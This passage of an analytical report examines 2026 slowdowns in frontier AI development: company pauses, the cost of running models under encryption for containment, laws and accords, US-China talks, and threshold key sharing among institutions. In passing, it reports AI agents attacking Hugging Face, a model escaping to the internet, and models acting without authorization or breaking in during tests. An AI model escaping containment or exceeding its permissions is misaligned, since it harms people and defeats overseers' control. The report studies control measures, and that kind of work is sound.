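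UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research runs, which would make up part of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day delay after it finishes training each model, during which its researchers may not use that model to improve the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A company that trained four such models a year would lose 56 days of its newest models' help with this work, but its staff could continue with older models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented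 all of these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty RL environments | Changes to the environments | About a month | Reinstated after repairs |
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face attack | RL on models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed under tighter controls |
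| OpenAI, July–August | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Largest planned RL run | Probably under six weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, July–August | Break-ins during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier RL | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
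| OpenAI, September | Unauthorized behavior in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | GPT-6 Astra already on sale |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

### What the companies asked of one another

Both companies wanted their rivals to slow down as well. In July a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for greater coordination. Axios described it as signed by all the leading AI companies, but Anthropic wrote only that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. A chief executive's signature is weaker than a company's commitment, and neither binds anyone to a particular delay.

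In September, Amodei asked for more delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. Calls for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He thought that with current models, "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

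He did not offer to have Anthropic delay by that year or two on its own. Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to admit outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, who could check whether it kept its promises. Limits on the speed of progress would need agreement between companies, and then between countries.

The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had already delayed one of its own models. President Donald Trump rejected the idea of guardrails in mid-September, and the Associated Press later reported that he had vowed never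 to "stifle" AI.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the subject a few hours after Amodei's November essay, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become. Such limits differ from a delay, since a company could move as fast as it liked until it reached the limit.

### How large an overhead would these delays cover?

The formula that turns an overhead into a delay also works in reverse. With computing growing by a factor g every year, a wait of d years covers an overhead of

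k = gᵈ

The table applies this to the delays that companies accepted or proposed.

| Delay | Example | k at g = 5 | k at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | OpenAI's August pause | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Six weeks | Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| One year | Lower end of Amodei's hope | 5 | 2.5 |
| Two years | Upper end of Amodei's hope | 25 | 6.3 |

If computing grows fast, a company willing to wait six weeks could accept a k of about 1.2. That would be enough for training on trusted hardware, where the highest measured k is 1.15. A k of 1.2 is also close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's early classifiers and the 20% of OpenAI's monitors. These figures may agree partly by luck, because the companies chose them at different times for different reasons, and a continuing overhead is easier to reverse than a lost month.

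Even the two years that Amodei hoped the whole industry might gain would cover a k of 10 only if computing grew quickly, and would be far too short for a k of 1,000. These values also slightly overstate what the companies accepted, because the formula treats each delay as a stop to all progress. During most of the pauses, researchers kept running smaller experiments, writing software and serving customers.

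### How much room do rivals leave?

The gap between the leading models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long a leading developer can delay a release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap at about four months in May 2026. After that, customers can get similar ability elsewhere, often at a lower price. Delaying also does less for safety by then, because other people can run an equally capable AI without containment.

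Six weeks is about a third of a four-month gap. A k of 10 would require a wait of 17 months, more than four times the gap, and a k of 1,000 would require a wait about 13 times as long as the gap. With fivefold annual growth, a developer that waited the full four months could cover a k of only about 1.7.

Competitors that keep their models private can be closer still. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, few companies would ever have the significant lead that Anthropic's February policy sets as a condition for pausing. Anthropic delayed its next model in November anyway, which was more than its policy required.

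The leader may be able to delay longer than a four-month gap suggests. Developers of open-weight models often train them on answers from stronger models, a method called distillation. If the leader postpones its next model, these developers have nothing better to copy, so the delay may slow them too. LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made this copying harder for Chinese companies, and had become less worried about those companies catching up.

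The gap also matters less when rivals slow down at similar times. OpenAI lost 25 days of RL training on its most advanced models in its August and September pauses, and Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks soon afterwards, so neither can have fallen far behind the other. If only one lab delayed for six weeks, its chance of winning against two equal rivals would fall from 33% to 31% under Gan's formula for the prize.

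### Do companies pay for safety or only for what they can spare?

One reading of these events is that companies accept delays and lost sales once they can see a danger. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody, yet OpenAI held back its largest training run. Within weeks it stopped again after a much smaller escape, and then shelved a model it could have sold. Anthropic's postponement is the best evidence for this reading, since the company had no incident to answer for and would have faced little criticism for starting on time.

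Other observers noticed how little changed. Axios wrote of the two companies in August that "neither is stopping", and OpenAI launched its most powerful model two weeks later. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, 11 days before it announced its delay, so it could easily afford to wait six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judged Anthropic's record to be mixed, because it sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic cannot build AI safely, but thezvi saw no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

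Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause delays a developer's work. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement of Anthropic's pause on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public pretence. Embedded evaluators could answer the question directly, but thezvi wrote that the companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

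A company might also limit its delays out of concern for safety. RogerDearnaley gave an example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads, and 60% if another company does. A delay that raised the careful company's 80% to 85% would help only if the chance of losing the lead because of it were below 20%. A company that cared only about profit would reason similarly about its own income, so short delays are consistent with either motive.

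The motives would be easier to tell apart if a company stopped for longer than its lead while its rivals kept going. No company did this in 2026. Anthropic's decision in January may be informative if its security is still not good enough then, because each further month of delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead.

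## Could rules or shared control make a large cost bearable?

A rule that slowed every developer equally would remove the risk of being overtaken, but not the direct cost of a safety measure. Common rules can therefore more easily make a long delay bearable than get anyone to pay for thousands of times as much computing.

### Which part of the cost a rule removes

In the earlier example, a developer refused a measure worth $1.5 billion to it, because the measure cost $0.2 billion directly and a year's delay gave rivals a 70% chance of taking a $20 billion prize. Suppose a rule binds most of those rivals and cuts that chance to 7%. One capable company outside the rule can be enough to leave that much risk. The developer's expected loss from delay is then $1.4 billion, which brings the total cost to $1.6 billion, so it still refuses.

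A common rule can also let companies pass the direct cost on to customers. If every company's costs rise together, each can raise its prices without losing customers to a cheaper rival. That might work for an overhead factor k of 1.2, but at a k of 10 many customers would stop buying.

Developers outside a rule also catch up over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. One estimate is that this requirement halves about every eight months. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, applies this rate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) to a case where the leading developers stop. A developer with a tenth of their computing power would match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

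Containment with a k of 1,000 means a wait of 4.3 years, even if computing grows fivefold a year. By then, an outsider with 1% of the leaders' computing would have nearly caught up with the systems the leaders were waiting to build, and it would be running them uncontained. The outsider would reach that point in about two years and four months if its computing grew 2.5-fold a year. These dates are uncertain because a general slowdown would leave fewer people working on algorithms, while AI systems that do research could speed up that work.

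### What the rules in force demand

The EU AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company could lose a large market that way, but the Act sets no waiting period before training or release.

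California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

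In the adoption condition, an avoided fine counts as a gain, G. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, which is negligible next to the extra $0.9 billion that a $100 million training run would cost at a k of 10. A European fine could be large enough to change a developer's decision, since 3% of revenue is $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. But the EU AI Act would first have to require containment.

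The only fixed delay in these rules is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who said industry pushback delayed the signing of that draft, including pushback from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. With computing growing fivefold a year, a 30-day wait would cover a k of about 1.14, and a 90-day wait about 1.5. Both figures overstate the burden, because a company can keep training its next model during the review.

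The White House accord of 29 September asks for four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board reads the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The law firm Baker Botts writes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and does not appear to cover the wider industry. Six companies signed it, so its reach is narrow even if all six comply.

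The signatories have since set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report, the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. These commitments mean more staff and audits, but none limits how fast a company may train.

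| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main demand | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | In force, with fines possible since August | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents in 72 hours | None |
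| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government early access | 30 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring, outside audit, board committee | None |

None of these measures mentions running a model under encryption to contain it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closest. It lists trusted hardware among the ways to protect unreleased model weights, but the purpose is to prevent theft rather than to contain an AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies rely on tests, monitoring and security, and neither company appears to have committed to encrypted containment.

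Existing law could still make an accident more expensive for the company that causes it. A federal task force is considering how to apply current liability laws to AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force must report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

### Restraint by one developer and by many

Carlsmith separates restraint by one developer from restraint by many. A developer can act alone by using up its lead on safety work or by dropping out of the race. Neither option requires anyone's agreement or gives anyone new power over other developers. But a developer can use its lead for safety work only until the lead runs out, and one that drops out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before, though it can still publish safety research that helps them.

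Restraint by many may be easier than it looks. Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to dispute the common assumption that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. If the first country builds superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%. If its rival does, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. The table adds illustrative values for the first country of 1 for a world it leads, 0.75 for a shared world, 0.5 for a world its rival leads and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first.

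| First country's choice | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hold back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The first country does better by matching its rival's choice to rush or hold back. With these values, it should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do so. Expecting a rival to rush can therefore cause the race that both wanted to avoid. The argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway.

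Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about rules within one country. A government could require each company to prove to a neutral regulator that its next step is safe, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. Companies would keep competing and would not have to share their methods with each other.

This is much harder between countries. An international inspector would need to see a developer's most valuable secrets, and each government would expect inspectors from a rival country to pass them on. Leaked methods would help secret projects, so the agreement would gain less time. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily but could miss research on algorithms, which is easy to hide. Carlsmith compares this with the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which ran for years despite a treaty because the treaty had no effective verification. Surveillance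 strict enough to find every hidden project would itself be frightening.

A country that had bought a thousand times as many chips to train under encryption could switch the encryption off and immediately use them all for ordinary training. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Chips built only for encrypted work would reduce this danger, but developers would also need a way to check that a rival had no other kind.

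Delay has drawbacks even if everyone complies, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith uses yearly risks of 0.75% that an individual dies and 0.1% that a catastrophe unrelated to AI ends civilisation's prospects. On those figures, each year of delay must lower the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. A wait of 4.3 years would have to lower it by roughly 0.4 to 4 points in all. He thinks safety research could easily lower the danger that fast for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

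He also objects to very high absolute standards for resuming, such as a formal proof of safety, because the other risks continue while people wait. This counts against Christiano's design, in which the verifier must never approve a harmful program. A rule that kept every AI encrypted until such a verifier existed might never release any of them.

Another objection is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either by regulating only themselves or by giving rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and does not claim that safety always outweighs it. He still favours substantial efforts to develop ways to slow down, and expects that large groups of nations could sustain a pause for at least a few years by controlling computing power.

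### The United States and China

Any common pace would have to include both the United States and China, whose talks have mostly concerned warnings and accidents. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November, a planned mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not working, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI, which any common safety standard would need.

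At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them (quoted in a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

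Meanwhile, the United States was tightening limits on China's access to AI chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Export limits may slow one side, but give it no reason to believe the other will slow down too.

### Sharing the key among five institutions

If containment worked, whoever held the key could decide alone whether to release a powerful AI, or could secretly decrypt it for their own use. To prevent this, five institutions could each hold a share of the key, and any three could decrypt the AI together. This is the secret sharing described earlier, with a parabola instead of a line.

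Suppose the key is 9 and numbers again run from 0 to 12. The parabola 9 + 2x + x² gives the five institutions the shares 12, 4, 11, 7 and 5. The first three can recover the key by computing 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 11 = 35 and subtracting 13 twice to get 9.

The institutions can decrypt without putting the key together in one place. In lattice-based encryption, decryption consists mostly of multiplying by the key. If the ciphertext is 2, the first three institutions multiply their shares by 2 and publish 24, 8 and 22. The same formula gives 3 × 24 − 3 × 8 + 22 = 70, which counts as 5. Multiplying the ciphertext by the key gives 2 × 9 = 18, which also counts as 5, so they have the right result and nobody has seen the key. In real schemes, each institution also adds a little random noise to its published number, which would otherwise reveal its share.

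No single institution can then release the AI, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing. Up to two institutions can refuse to take part or lose their shares without blocking a decision. If each institution has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.12%.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the institutions may not be independent. A government that controls three of the five controls the key. Two American institutions, two Chinese ones and a neutral fifth would stop either country from decrypting alone, but the fifth would then decide every dispute between them. Any three institutions could collude to decrypt a model that failed its test, and they may leave no trace. Any three could also keep a safe model encrypted indefinitely by refusing to decrypt it, perhaps because their countries are behind in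 the race. Raising the threshold would make collusion harder but blocking easier, and lowering it would do the opposite.

| Institutions needed to decrypt | Number that can collude to decrypt | Number that can block by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Sharing the key adds little computing, but the meetings to approve each decryption may be a bigger burden. If a project needed ten decryptions and each took a week to approve, it would wait ten weeks, which is longer than the six weeks Anthropic postponed its next model.

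Once three institutions approve the release of a whole model, their shares no longer give them control over it. They would keep some control if they decrypted only individual answers, but then they would have to take part every time someone used the AI.

The encryption could also weaken with time, and shared keys do not protect against someone who can decrypt without them. On 30 November, Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical attack on some of the lattice mathematics behind two encryption standards, though it posed no practical threat, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

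### Would the key holders be too powerful?

Some critics of containment think giving a few people control over a superintelligent AI may be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if those people mean well. Better containment allows fewer people to reach the model, so more depends on each of them.

Defenders can reply that control is already concentrated. A few companies each decide alone what to train and when to release it, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without asking anyone outside the company. A company that held its own key would have about as much power as it has now, and sharing the key among five institutions would leave each of them with less than that.

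The reply is sound for release decisions, but containment would also remove a check that exists today. Engineers who work with an unencrypted model can notice that it behaves strangely, or that managers are misusing it. Researchers inside OpenAI raised the concerns that halted GPT-6.1 Astra, and under encryption they would have seen only the result of an automatic test.

Carlsmith worries most about agreements that merge AI development into one international project, or that rely on one country's military dominance for enforcement. Ordinary competition may also concentrate power, and a slower pace would give societies time to build checks against it. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and setting an end date for their powers. For containment, one group could hold the key shares while another ran the computers, so nobody controlled both.

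### Paying for containment with public money

A subsidy could cover the direct cost that remains under a common rule. In the earlier example, a measure that added $9 billion to a $1 billion run was worth $1.5 billion to the company and $15 billion to society, so a subsidy of a little over $7.5 billion would persuade the company and still leave society better off. If k were above 16, the extra cost would exceed the benefit to society.

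A larger danger would justify a larger subsidy. If the accident would do $30 trillion of damage, cutting its probability by 5 percentage points is worth $1.5 trillion, enough to cover a k of about 1,500 on a $1 billion run. At a k of 12,000, containing the same run would cost $12 trillion, about twice what the Allies spent on the Second World War in today's money, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites. No government could buy that much computing at short notice at any price.

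Public money would probably do more good funding research on faster encryption than subsidizing one company's contained run, because everyone could use the resulting software. The subsidy would help only that run, and the company might use the savings to speed up its other work.

A costly requirement without a subsidy could also drive out smaller developers. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. That concern would apply strongly to containment, since only the richest companies could afford even a tenfold cost.

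### Encrypting a few high-risk tests

A narrower rule could require encryption only for certain dangerous tests, such as 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. On a B200 GPU, Llama-3-8B takes 241 seconds to generate a one-token answer to an encrypted prompt. Using the earlier assumptions that hiding the weights makes this 30 times slower and that the model is 100 times as large, each question would take about eight days of GPU time. The whole test would take about 200,000 GPU-hours and cost around $400,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

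That is under 3% of the 7.2 million GPU-hours in the earlier training-run example, well within the overheads developers have accepted for other safeguards. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the encrypted weights of such a model would fill about 22,000 terabytes with the layout described earlier.

Encrypted tests could also ease the secrecy problem between rival countries. An inspector could submit encrypted questions, the developer could supply encrypted weights, and three of the five institutions could decrypt only the score. The developer would not learn the questions, and the inspector would not learn how the model works. This would require agreement on the questions and the pass mark, but not a general definition of a safe AI.

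But multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, and the escapes of 2026 happened when models were using tools. To test tool use under encryption, the operator would have to encrypt the simulated computers as well, and the model would have to write far more than one token per task. At the speed that Yu and colleagues measured, Llama-3-8B would need about 112 days on one A100 GPU to write 100,000 tokens. With the same allowances for hidden weights and a larger model, a task of that length would take about 900 years of GPU time.
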